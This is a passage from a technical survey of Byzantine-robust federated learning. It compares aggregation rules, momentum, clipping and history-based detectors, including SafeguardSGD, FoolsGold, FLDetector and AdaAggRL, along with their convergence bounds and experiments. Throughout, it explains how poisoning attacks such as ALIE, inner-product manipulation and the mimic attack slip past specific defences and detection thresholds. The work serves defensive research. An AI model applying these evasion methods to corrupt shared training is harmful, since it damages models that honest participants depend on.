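An attacker can respond by making the bias smaller. With β = 0.9, a bias of 0.115 is half a standard deviation, so it is as hard to spot as a bias of 0.5 was without momentum, but the median's error is only about 0.06. Momentum helps even when the attackers go undetected, because it reduces the spread of the honest vectors, and a robust rule's error depends on that spread.

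The disadvantage of momentum is that it includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. If the model changes quickly, an average over a hundred rounds will be out of date. Karimireddy and colleagues address this in their analysis by tying the momentum coefficient β to the learning rate η. They set 1 − β = 8Lη, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change as the model changes. Stronger momentum therefore requires a smaller learning rate.

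Like larger batches, momentum does nothing about differences between the clients' data.

### Centered clipping

The proof for client momentum requires a robust rule whose expected squared error is at most cδρ², where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. This resembles the definition of κ, with cδ in place of κ, but here the error must be zero when there are no attackers. Krum and both medians fail this requirement because they can differ from the mean even when every client is honest. Allouah and colleagues later showed that the trimmed mean meets it.

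Karimireddy and colleagues designed centered clipping for the purpose. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the aggregate from the previous round. It measures how far each client's vector is from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ, and adds the average of the shortened differences to v:

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

It can repeat this step, but the default is to do it once.

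In the example of the seven clients who send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, the honest mean is 1.04. If the previous aggregate was 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the five honest differences are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the server keeps them unchanged. It cuts the two attackers' differences from 9 to 0.5. The seven differences then average 0.17, so the new aggregate is 1.17. If the server had started from 0, it would have clipped every client's difference to 0.5, returned 0.5, and needed two more steps to reach 1.17.

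A good starting point therefore saves work, and the last aggregate is usually a good one because the model changes only a little between rounds. But it does not give the server any memory of individual clients. Centered clipping without client momentum is permutation-invariant, and in the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, its accuracy and that of the other rules dropped markedly under ALIE.

Centered clipping takes little computation because the server compares each vector with one reference point, whereas Krum requires comparing every pair of vectors. Unlike the medians, it also does not discard minorities. On the unbalanced MNIST data, models trained with the medians learned only two of the ten classes, but the imbalance did not affect centered clipping.

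Its formal guarantee is weak. For δ up to 0.1, after l steps from a starting point v₀, the expected squared distance to the honest mean is at most

(9.7δ)ˡ · 3E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ²

With δ = 0.1, each step is guaranteed to reduce the first term by only 3%, and the second term is 400ρ², so the result could be 20 times as far from the honest mean as two honest vectors typically are from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and practical results are much better. The proof is also for a slightly different procedure, which uses two thirds of the clients to find a starting point and the remaining third for a final step. The researchers expect the simpler version to behave similarly but leave its analysis to future work.

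Nobody has a reliable way to choose the radius τ. A radius that is too small distorts honest vectors, while one that is too large lets f attackers shift the result by up to fτ/n in one step. The formula in the proof depends on the honest spread ρ, the error of the starting point and δ, none of which are available to the server. For δ = 0.1 and a starting error equal to ρ, it gives a radius of more than 10ρ, so most honest vectors would pass unclipped.

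Karimireddy and colleagues used τ = 100 in their experiments. They also tried 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum and found accuracy stable. Gradients in a small image network are unlikely to be anywhere near 1,000 in length, so clipping at that radius is close to plain averaging. Plain averaging might also have withstood the attack in that test, so the stable accuracy is only limited evidence that the choice of τ matters little.

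### How fast training converges

With client momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is, up to constants and smaller terms, at most

√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ))

The bound goes to zero as the run length T grows, so the permanent error of the memoryless rules disappears. This is because the proof uses a smaller learning rate for longer runs, which brings the momentum coefficient closer to one and reduces the spread among honest clients.

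The term 1/n reflects the usual benefit of averaging over many clients. Without attackers, it is the only term left, and the rate is the standard one for distributed training. The term δ reflects the effect of the attack, and adding clients does not reduce it. With 25 clients, two of them Byzantine, the sum is 0.12 instead of 0.04, so reaching a given accuracy takes three times as many rounds as without the attackers. With 1,000 clients and the same proportion of attackers, the sum is 0.081, so forty times as many clients reduce the number of rounds by only a third. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the same limit appears in ordinary robust estimation of a mean and cannot be improved.

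The short formula leaves out the constant c, which multiplies δ in the full theorem and is 4,000 for centered clipping. With two attackers among 25 clients, the guarantee then requires at least 8,000 times as many rounds as training without attackers. The theorem shows that the error vanishes and how it depends on n, δ and T, but it does not predict how long a real run will take.

The bound contains no G² because the theorem assumes that all clients sample from the same data. The theorem also guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, so the model may stop at a saddle point rather than a minimum.

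### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients training a small residual network (ResNet-20) for 100 passes over the data. They used batches of 32 images, small enough that noise in the gradients could hide an attack. They compared Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and centered clipping, each with β at 0, 0.9 and 0.99. The attacks were ALIE, inner-product manipulation, label-flipping (training on wrong labels) and bit-flipping (corrupting the numbers sent).

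Momentum generally made every rule faster and more accurate, especially under the two time-coupled attacks. Centered clipping did best in almost all runs. Under ALIE and inner-product manipulation, it nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

The accuracies appear only as curves, from two runs with different random seeds, so the size of the gains is hard to state. The number of attackers is also unclear. The main text gives five of 25, or 11 for inner-product manipulation, while the appendix gives 11 for all the attacks. The reported strength of ALIE, z ≈ 1.06, matches 11 attackers, whereas five would give about 0.25.

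Either number is well above the 10% that the proof for centered clipping allows. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method works beyond its guarantee, but only on data that all clients share and against attacks not designed to defeat it.

### Momentum on the server

Client momentum requires the same clients to return in many rounds, because a phone that trains a given model only once has no earlier gradients to average. The server can keep the running average instead, so that clients only send gradients. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach with intermittently participating devices in mind.

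The server first applies a robust rule to the gradients, which gives an aggregate a, and then updates its own momentum vector z and the model x. In the standard "heavy-ball" version it computes

z ← βz + a
x ← x − ηz

Nesterov's version keeps the first line but replaces the second with x ← x − η(βz + a), which gives the newest aggregate more weight and the accumulated past less. Neither version multiplies a by 1 − β, so a steady gradient builds up to an effective step of η/(1 − β), which is 20 times η when β = 0.95.

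Server momentum averages gradients after the robust rule has been applied, so it smooths out random error but preserves any bias the attackers have introduced into the rule's output. In the example with five attackers, the median without client momentum is 0.27 too low on average, and averaging a hundred such medians gives a very steady estimate that is still 0.27 too low. Since the server stores only aggregates, the method is also permutation-invariant, and the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies when the rule is memoryless.

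Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own convergence bound. After K rounds with an effective step s = η/(1 − β), the average squared gradient is at most

2Δ/(qKs) + Lφc₂s/q

Here Δ is the initial excess loss, and q measures how closely the aggregate's direction matches that of the true gradient. For rules with a finite κ, c₂ includes a term 2κ(σ² + G²). Momentum leaves κ, σ² and G² unchanged, and Xu and colleagues state that it cannot lower the error floor set by the rule. Client momentum, by contrast, reduces the noise before the rule aggregates the vectors.

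The factor φ is 1 without momentum. For β = 0.95, it is about 37 with Nesterov's version and 39 with heavy-ball. The bound therefore favours Nesterov's version by only 5%, and it gives no reason to prefer either to plain gradient descent with the same effective step.

The experiments are more favourable. On CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, evenly mixed data and no attack, Nesterov momentum reached 54% accuracy with 37% of the communication that plain gradient descent needed. Both used Krum and sent the same amount per round, so momentum saved communication by needing fewer rounds. Its effective step was ten times as long, which probably explains much of the gain. That step was also available when plain gradient descent was tuned, but the tuning was for accuracy under an attack that reverses the average gradient, and a shorter step did better there.

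Too much momentum is harmful. On MNIST with η fixed at 0.01, β = 0.95 worked best, and β = 0.99 caused oscillations under the reversal attack. With β = 0.999, which gives an effective step of 10, accuracy eventually fell to chance level even without an attack.

Attacks designed to get past robust rules showed how much the effectiveness of server momentum depends on the aggregation rule used with it. On MNIST, the trimmed mean and Bulyan collapsed under both ALIE and inner-product manipulation. Krum collapsed under ALIE, and under inner-product manipulation it stayed at chance level for about 700 steps before reaching roughly 85% accuracy. The plain mean withstood inner-product manipulation, as the arithmetic above suggests, but failed under ALIE. Only centered clipping reached high accuracy under both attacks.

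### Variance reduction and gradient differences

A client can measure how much its gradient has changed since the last model instead of averaging many old gradients. Suppose the loss on example j is (x − aⱼ)²/2. Its gradient, x − aⱼ, varies between examples. But if the client computes one example's gradient at both the old model x and the new model x′, the difference is exactly x′ − x whichever example it picked. For more complicated losses some noise remains, but it is at most proportional to the length of the step.

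Karimireddy and colleagues use this to correct the staleness of momentum. Each client sends

dᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ(x′) + β[dᵢ + gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x)]

with both gradients computed on the same batch. The added difference carries the old average forward to the new model. The convergence bound then falls as T^(−2/3) rather than T^(−1/2). To make it ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many rounds, instead of 100. In exchange, the client computes two gradients per round, and the proof needs a stronger smoothness assumption.

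Other methods rely on each client's dataset being finite. Byrd-SAGA, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the first to use variance reduction against Byzantine clients. It builds on SAGA, which stores the most recent gradient for every training example and uses the stored gradients to cancel noise in new ones. The server combines the gradients that clients send by taking their geometric median.

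Byz-VR-MARINA, from Gorbunov and colleagues (2023), avoids that storage. The server keeps an estimate g of the overall gradient, and in each round it makes a random choice that applies to all clients:

gᵢ = ∇fᵢ(x′) with probability p
gᵢ = g + ∇fᵢⱼ(x′) − ∇fᵢⱼ(x) otherwise

In the first case, each honest client computes the gradient over all its data. In the second, it picks one example j and sends the old estimate plus the change in that example's gradient. The server then applies a robust rule to the gᵢ to get the new g. If a client holds m examples and p is 1/m, it computes an average of only about three single-example gradients per round. Errors that the attackers introduce into g can persist until the next round of full gradients.

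The method is consistent with the lower bound even though no one tracks individual clients, because the bound concerns noise that clients cannot remove. In rounds where clients compute gradients over their entire datasets, there is no sampling noise, so σ² is zero, though the differences between clients' data remain.

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to systems that use only some clients in each round. In these systems, attackers who are a minority overall can be a majority in a particular round. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks five at random, at least three will be Byzantine in about 5% of rounds. A robust rule gives no protection in those rounds, and one of them can be enough to ruin the model. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi avoided the problem by requiring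 at least three times as many participants per round as there are Byzantine clients in total, which would be 60 in this example.

The solution of Malinovsky and colleagues is to clip each gradient difference to a radius of

λ = α‖x′ − x‖

An honest client's gradient difference on any example is never longer than L‖x′ − x‖, so with α = L the server would not clip any honest client's difference. Even if every sampled client is Byzantine, clipping limits the change in g to an amount proportional to the model's last step. The method provably converges even if the server samples only one client in each round with clipping. The server does not clip in rounds with full gradients, so it may need a larger sample in those rounds to avoid a Byzantine majority.

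This radius adjusts as training slows down and does not depend on the noise level, unlike the radius in centered clipping. But the server must still choose α, and L is usually unknown for a neural network. Compression makes the choice harder. A common scheme sends a random 1% of the coordinates, multiplied by 100 so that the result matches the original on average. An honest difference can then be up to 100 times as long, and a radius that leaves it intact also lets attackers send differences of that length.

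Malinovsky and colleagues also suggest clipping as a heuristic for adapting other robust methods to partial participation. Without such a step, whether training withstands an attack depends on the aggregation rule. When Xu and colleagues sampled half of the clients at each step on MNIST, the coordinate-wise median collapsed under two attacks that reverse the average gradient, while Krum and the geometric median did not. Malinovskii's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), includes the clipping method but still lists realistic Byzantine robustness as future work.

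## Scoring clients by their past updates

With client momentum, each client averages its own gradients and sends the server only the result. The server can instead keep its own record of what each client has sent, and remove or down-weight clients whose record looks suspicious. This requires clients that keep one identity and return many times, which is realistic for hospitals but much less so for phones. Methods differ in what they count as suspicious. Some look for clients whose updates differ too much from those of other clients, some for clients whose updates are too similar to each other, and some for clients whose updates depart from their own earlier ones. The choice of criterion greatly affects whether honest clients with unusual data are removed or down-weighted.

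### The accumulation argument

Suppose an honest client's gradient has noise of standard deviation σ in some coordinate, and an attacker shifts its own gradient by 0.1σ every round. Over T rounds the shifts add up to 0.1σT, while independent noise adds up to a standard deviation of only σ√T. The total shift is therefore 0.1√T standard deviations, which reaches one after 100 rounds and four after 1,600. If the noise is normally distributed, an honest client with typical data would stray four standard deviations or more in about one in 16,000 cases.

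An honest client with permanently unusual data also accumulates a deviation from the average. If its true gradient differs from the average by 0.1σ, the server cannot distinguish its record from the attacker's. If the difference is 0.5σ, the accumulated deviation reaches four standard deviations after 64 rounds, so the server would remove the honest client long before it caught the attacker.

The server could spare this client by raising its threshold to allow 0.5σ per round, but an attacker could then add that much bias every round indefinitely. With a threshold of 4σ√T, an attacker can average only about 0.04σ per round if it is to stay below the threshold for 10,000 rounds. Keeping a record helps because the threshold grows with √T, but such a threshold is safe for honest clients only if their true gradients are nearly the same.

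### Filtering on accumulated gradients

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turned this argument into an algorithm called SafeguardSGD. For each client, the server adds up the gradients it has received since the start of the current time window. Up to a scaling factor, the sum is

Bᵢ = gᵢ,₁ + gᵢ,₂ + … + gᵢ,ₜ

The server looks for a client whose sum lies within distance R of the sums of more than half the clients, and uses that sum as a stand-in for the median. It then removes every client whose sum is more than 2R away from it, and averages the latest gradients of the clients that remain.

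The factor of two protects honest clients. With high probability, all honest sums lie within R of one another. The stand-in is within R of more than half the clients' sums, at least one of which is honest, so every honest sum is within 2R of the stand-in. Attackers may stay in the pool, but the total bias they can add grows only with the square root of the window's length, because R does.

The server keeps two such sums, one over a short window and one over a long window. Each sum resets to zero at fixed intervals instead of covering a sliding window. The proof uses both because showing that the loss falls while gradients are large requires a different window length from showing that the model moves away from saddle points.

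The method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues reaches a gradient of length ε in a number of rounds proportional to (δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For client momentum, δ replaces δ². With 25 clients, two of them Byzantine (n = 25, δ = 0.08), the sum in brackets is 0.046 for the first method and 0.12 for client momentum. The better rate requires a stronger assumption. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that the noise in every gradient stays below a fixed limit, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues limit only its variance. The server can also reach an approximate local minimum if it adds random noise to its steps, but the bound on the number of rounds then grows with the number of weights in the model.

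The proof requires that fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, that they keep their identities, and that every honest client has the same expected gradient (G² = 0).

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the filter by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them Byzantine. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Training on the honest clients alone reached 91.7 per cent. Zeno is an earlier defence that scores updates on a few samples held by the server.

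| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 22.4 |
| Flipped labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 91.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Reversed gradients scaled by 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 74.5 |

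Four attackers among ten clients exceed Krum's limit, but even with three, Krum reached only 22.4% accuracy under ALIE. The filter caught every attacker under ALIE but none under flipped labels or old gradients, and those two attacks did no harm. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the attack in the last row to stay just inside the filter's thresholds. The filter caught none of these attackers either, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same attack reduced accuracy to 60%, compared with about 68% under ALIE.

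Setting the thresholds required a trial run on a client known to be honest, which a real server may not have. Restoring all clients to the pool every six passes over the data lets a client return after a temporary fault, and accuracy under ALIE remained good with this change.

### FoolsGold and suspicious similarity

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, assume that honest clients hold different data and therefore send different updates. The attacker controls many fake clients, or Sybils, that all push the model towards the same goal, such as reading every 1 as a 7. The paper's method, FoolsGold, therefore treats similarity between updates as the sign of an attack. It sets no limit on the number of Sybils, but every class must occur in the data of at least one honest client.

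The server adds up each client's updates to get a vector Hᵢ and computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

sᵢⱼ = cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)

For neural networks it uses only the output layer, and it can concentrate on the weights there that most affect predictions. Let vᵢ be client i's highest similarity to anyone else. If vⱼ is higher than vᵢ, the server multiplies sᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This step, which Fung and colleagues call pardoning, protects an honest client that happens to resemble a Sybil. The client's score is then

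aᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

The server divides all scores by the largest one, so at least one client scores 1. It then converts each score a into a weight, ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With this default setting, clients scoring below 0.38 get zero weight and those scoring above 0.62 get full weight.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and 0.3 to an honest client. Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity from 0.3 to 0.09, so its score is 0.91, while each Sybil scores 0.01. After rescaling, the honest client has a weight of 1 and each Sybil has a weight of 0.

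In the main MNIST tests, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit. Without a defence, two Sybils that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack even when Fung and colleagues added 990 Sybils. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients, although the researchers gave it the exact number of Sybils. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), whose method builds on FoolsGold, also found FoolsGold far more resistant to Sybils than plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

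FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no accomplices sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum configured for one attacker, and the combination withstood a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time. They acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker with enough Sybils can evade the method.

The formula causes a different problem when honest clients hold similar data. Suppose the honest clients' accumulated updates have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and a lone attacker's have a similarity of 0.1 to theirs. The honest clients then score 0.1 and the attacker scores 0.99. After rescaling, the honest clients have no weight and the attacker controls the model.

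Keeping a history makes this more likely, because it averages out the noise that makes honest updates differ. If the noise in one update has a total variance 100 times the squared length of the true gradient, the updates of two clients with the same kind of data have a similarity of about 0.01 in one round. If the true gradient stays constant, the similarity of their histories rises to 0.5 after 100 rounds and 0.91 after 1,000.

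Fung and colleagues tested honest clients with evenly mixed data against five Sybils, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. But they had switched off the history for these runs, as they had for most of their experiments. They tested the history separately, with five Sybils that used a batch size of one to make their updates noisy. The attack failed only when the history was on. The published results show that a history helps against noisy Sybils, but not how it affects honest clients whose data are alike.

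### Predicting a client's next update

FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares each client with its own past. When the model moves from x to x′, a client's gradient should change by an amount that depends on the curvature of its loss. As *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) sets out, the server uses this to predict the next update:

ĝᵢ(x′) = gᵢ(x) + H(x′ − x)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. It is too large to compute for a neural network, so the server approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that infers curvature from recent changes in the model and its gradient.

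The suspicion score is the distance between the predicted and actual updates, averaged over several rounds. *FedSECA* (2024) uses ten rounds in its comparison with FLDetector. The server then applies a gap statistic, which estimates how many clusters the scores form. If there is more than one, the server splits the clients into two groups by k-means clustering and keeps the group with the lower scores.

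This approach can penalise unusual clients less than a filter on accumulated gradients does. If client i's loss is h(x − aᵢ)²/2, its gradient changes by h(x′ − x) when the model moves from x to x′, whatever the value of aᵢ, so a client whose best model is far from everyone else's is just as predictable as the others.

However, FLDetector uses one approximate Hessian for all clients, and clients with different data usually have different curvature. If the shared estimate of h is 1 and a client's true value is 3, the prediction is off by twice the length of the model's step in every round. *FedRecover* (2022) found that using a shared Hessian for the related task of repairing a poisoned model could reduce accuracy almost to random guessing. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a detector that estimates a separate Hessian for each client and clusters the prediction errors over a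 sliding window. *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) replaces the Hessian with a predictor trained on past client and global gradients.

Consistency is also weak evidence that an update is harmless. An attacker can add the same vector to its update every round without raising its prediction error, because the vector appears in both the previous update and the current one and cancels out. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that FLDetector suits attackers who stay the same throughout, and that it cannot recognise the first malicious updates from a formerly honest client.

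Later tests of FLDetector have mostly been unfavourable. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* compares it with FLANDERS, which treats updates as a time series and looks for anomalies. When 20% of clients were malicious, FLANDERS outperformed FLDetector, and it flagged every attacker and no honest clients under all but one of the attacks. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector failed to identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributes this to differences between the clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often classify honest clients as malicious, especially when the attackers have different aims.

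All three papers propose defences that compete with FLDetector, so showing its weaknesses helps their case. The explanation based on heterogeneity is still plausible, because FLDetector uses one shared Hessian for all clients.

### Combining short and long histories

A client with blurred photographs or wrong labels can look malicious even if it follows the protocol. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) presents MUD-HoG, which uses short and long gradient histories to separate attackers from these unreliable clients. The paper reports that MUD-HoG withstood up to 47.5% malicious clients with an accuracy loss of about 1%.

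LSH-FL, from Beihang University, also uses two time scales, but for different purposes. *Enhancing poisoning attack mitigation in federated learning* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2025) perturbs recent gradients and bases its defence on older ones. A Frontiers Journals press release, *Enhancing Poisoning Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* (2026), describes the sequence. Each client trains the model it receives on its own data, then adds random noise to its short-term gradients before uploading them. The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, a formal limit on how much an upload can reveal about any one training example. The server then combines each client's gradients over a longer period, looks for abnormal trends and removes the clients that show them.

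The method therefore assumes that attackers leave a recognisable trend in their long-term record. According to the release, the noise also makes it harder for attackers to hide in recent updates. This is hard to reconcile with clients adding the noise themselves, since a Byzantine client can leave it out.

Noise also delays detection. If it doubles the standard deviation of honest gradients, a bias that took 1,600 rounds to reach four standard deviations now takes 6,400.

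The published figures come from the developers' own experiments, reported in an earlier release, Frontiers Journals' *New Defense Strategy for Federated Learning, Capping Accuracy Loss at 0.47%* (2025). On MNIST with flipped labels, accuracy fell by 0.47%, compared with more than 3% for earlier defences such as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, it fell by less than 4% when half the clients were malicious, while Krum and Multi-Krum failed when more than 40% were.

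No defence that relies on updates alone can guarantee protection against every attacker when half the clients are malicious, so the result reported for that case must depend on how the simulated attackers behaved. The release omits the number of clients and how the researchers divided the data among them, so its figures are no evidence about honest clients with unusual data.

### Learning the scores

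The methods described so far use fixed formulas to turn a client's record into a score. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaAggRL, which lets the server learn how to weigh different kinds of evidence. The method assumes that an honest client's data stay much the same from round to round, whereas a manipulated update does not correspond to any stable dataset.

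The server has no access to the client's data, so it tries to reconstruct them. It starts with 16 random images and adjusts them over 30 steps to make the gradient they would produce resemble the client's update. A pretrained network converts the images into feature vectors. The server then measures three similarities: between the client's current and past features, between its current features and the average over all clients, and between its past features and that average. A fourth score measures how closely the gradient from the reconstructed images matches the update.

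A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses how much each of the four scores counts and the threshold below which a client gets no weight. The server also keeps a counter for each client, which goes up by one whenever the client falls below the threshold and down by one otherwise. It divides the client's weight by λ raised to the power of the counter, where λ is at least 1, so the penalty grows rapidly for a client that repeatedly falls below the threshold.

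The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On MNIST with moderately skewed labels, AdaAggRL reached 95.6% accuracy under an attack that itself uses reinforcement learning, while the best of five other defences reached 49.0%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where AdaAggRL reached 75.3% and FLTrust reached 64.5%. Under the other three attacks, AdaAggRL beat the best alternative by only 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points on the skewed MNIST data, so its main advantage is against one adaptive attack. The server learns its policy in a simulation that includes malicious clients, so the results depend on how closely the simulated attackers match the real ones.

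A client's consistency with its past updates is not enough to show that it is honest. In one experiment, AdaAggRL performed worse without the two comparisons with the average over all clients, because some attackers' reconstructed data differed from everyone else's in a stable way. But an honest client with unusual data also differs in a stable way. AdaAggRL can learn to give these comparisons less weight when clients' data are heterogeneous, but this makes consistent attackers harder to detect.

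The method has a more basic conflict with federated learning, whose purpose is to keep the server from learning about clients' data. AdaAggRL reconstructs data by gradient inversion, a technique otherwise used to attack clients' privacy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that the method does not need precise images. They also suggest that an attacker might respond by optimising a harmful update while keeping the reconstructed data stable.

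### Using history to correct client drift

A record of past gradients can also serve to correct honest clients, whose models drift apart during local training. SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with control variates. Each client keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own recent gradient, and the server keeps the average c of these estimates. During local training, the client replaces its usual step with

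y ← y − η(gᵢ(y) − cᵢ + c)

The correction subtracts the client's own typical direction and adds the average direction across all clients. This is gradient tracking in the strict sense, because the correction follows the average gradient as training proceeds.

Suppose client A has the loss x²/2 and client B has the loss 3(x − 1)²/2. The sum is lowest at 0.75. If both train until they reach their own optimum, A returns 0, B returns 1, and the average is 0.5. At 0.75, the clients' gradients are 0.75 and −0.75. SCAFFOLD uses these as their control variates, so c is 0. A's corrected gradient is then y − 0.75, and B's is 3(y − 1) + 0.75. Both are zero at 0.75, so both clients stay at the shared optimum however long they train.

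SCAFFOLD assumes that every client reports its control variate honestly. If a Byzantine third client reports a control variate of 3, c becomes 1. A then trains towards −0.25 and B towards 0.42, so the attacker has corrupted the honest clients' models. Both are now below 0.75, so taking their median would not recover the optimum. The server could apply a robust rule to the control variates instead, but these differ between honest clients because their data differ, so the rule's error would again depend on G².

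*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods that avoid control variates. DRAG is for settings where all clients are honest, and BR-DRAG extends it to settings where some are Byzantine.

In DRAG, the server keeps a running average r of past aggregated updates and sends it to the clients with the model. Each client measures how far its update u points away from r and rotates it towards r by a corresponding amount:

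λ = c(1 − cos(u, r))
v = (1 − λ)u + λ(‖u‖/‖r‖)r

Here c is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to SCAFFOLD's control variates. If r = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and c = 0.5, then λ is 0.5 and the client sends (0.5, 0.5). Even without attackers, the correction adds a term proportional to c(2σ² + 9G²) to DRAG's convergence bound, and a smaller learning rate does not reduce this term.

DRAG offers little protection against attackers, since they can influence r and can ignore the instruction to rotate their own updates. In BR-DRAG the server therefore does the rotation itself and scales every update to the length of r:

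v = (1 − λ)(‖r‖/‖u‖)u + λr

The Byzantine-resilient version also no longer calculates r from past updates. It trains the current model for a few steps on its own trusted dataset and uses the resulting change as r, so it relies on clean data, as FLTrust does.

BR-DRAG differs from FLTrust in how it treats an update that points in a different direction from the reference r. When r is (1, 0), FLTrust gives the honest update (0, 1) no weight, while BR-DRAG with c = 0.5 keeps it but changes it to (0.5, 0.5). BR-DRAG modifies attackers' updates in the same way. With c = 0.5, every modified update moves the model along r by at least half the length of r, whatever the client sent, but each attacker can still push the model at right angles to r by up to about 0.65 times the length of r. As c approaches 1, an update exactly opposite to r becomes a step in the direction of r that is nearly three times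 as long as r.

This explains how Xiao and colleagues can prove convergence with any proportion of malicious clients. To do so, they assume that honest updates, weighted for their lengths, agree on average with the trusted direction. One version of their theorem also sets c with a formula that depends on the fraction of malicious clients in the round and the direction of those clients' updates, neither of which the server knows.

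The simulations used 40 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and Dirichlet parameters of 0.1 and 0.5. Xiao and colleagues report that BR-DRAG withstood skewed data and high proportions of attackers better than FLTrust and the geometric median.

The default trusted dataset has 3,000 samples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 1,250 per client on average, so the server holds more than twice as much data as a typical client. Xiao and colleagues suggest building the trusted set from data the institution already owns, or from hand-checked samples that people contribute with explicit consent. They also recommend removing duplicates and outliers, and auditing the set periodically.

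The trusted data must be representative of the clients' data as well as clean. The analysis assumes that gradients from the trusted set are samples of the gradient of the clients' overall objective, which is true only if the set has the same mix of data as the clients combined. If a rare disease appears at only one hospital and is missing from the trusted set, BR-DRAG will keep that hospital's update but rotate it towards a direction computed without any cases of the disease.

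## What can be proved when clients hold different data

Suppose four honest clients send the update 0 and a fifth, whose data is unusual, sends 5. The honest mean is 1. Two Byzantine clients also send 0. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0, so the fifth client has no influence on the model. The plain mean returns 5/7, or about 0.71, which is much closer to 1.

Longer training does not remove this error. If client i's loss is (x − aᵢ)²/2, and the honest clients' values of aᵢ are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, their average loss is lowest at x = 1. If two attackers always behave like clients with aᵢ = 0, a model trained with the median settles at x = 0 instead.

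A better rule would not help, for the same reason that the robustness coefficient κ has a minimum. The server would receive the same seven numbers if the honest clients were five of those that sent 0, and any rule with a finite κ would then have to return exactly 0.

### The mimic attack

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack they call mimic. All the Byzantine clients copy the same honest client's update. Each copy is a valid update, so the server has no reason to reject it, but together the copies give that client's data too much weight. Attackers can evade a check for exact duplicates by adding a little noise, and a check for near-duplicates could also reject honest clients, since those with similar data send similar updates.

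The attackers can copy any honest client, but some choices do more damage. For roughly the first pass over the data, they watch the honest updates and use Oja's method to estimate the direction z in which those updates vary most, refining the estimate as each new set arrives. After that, they copy whichever honest update lies furthest along z, which exaggerates the largest difference between the clients.

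This version requires access to the honest updates. An attacker without that access could get a similar effect by training all its clients correctly on the same kind of data.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. When they sorted the data by label, Krum reached 37% accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 64% and the geometric median 79%. The plain mean reached 93% and centered clipping 92%. With evenly mixed data, every rule stayed above 90%.

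The plain mean does well because mimicry can shift it only by f/n times the distance between the copied update and the honest mean. In the example with seven clients, that is 2/7 of 1, or 0.29. Centered clipping behaves like the mean when its radius is wide. With a radius of 5 and a previous aggregate of 0, it clips nothing in the example and returns 0.71. With a radius of 1, it settles at about 0.17. The wide radius that protects the unusual client also restricts attackers less, so success against mimicry is weak evidence of success against other attacks.

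### An error that no algorithm can remove

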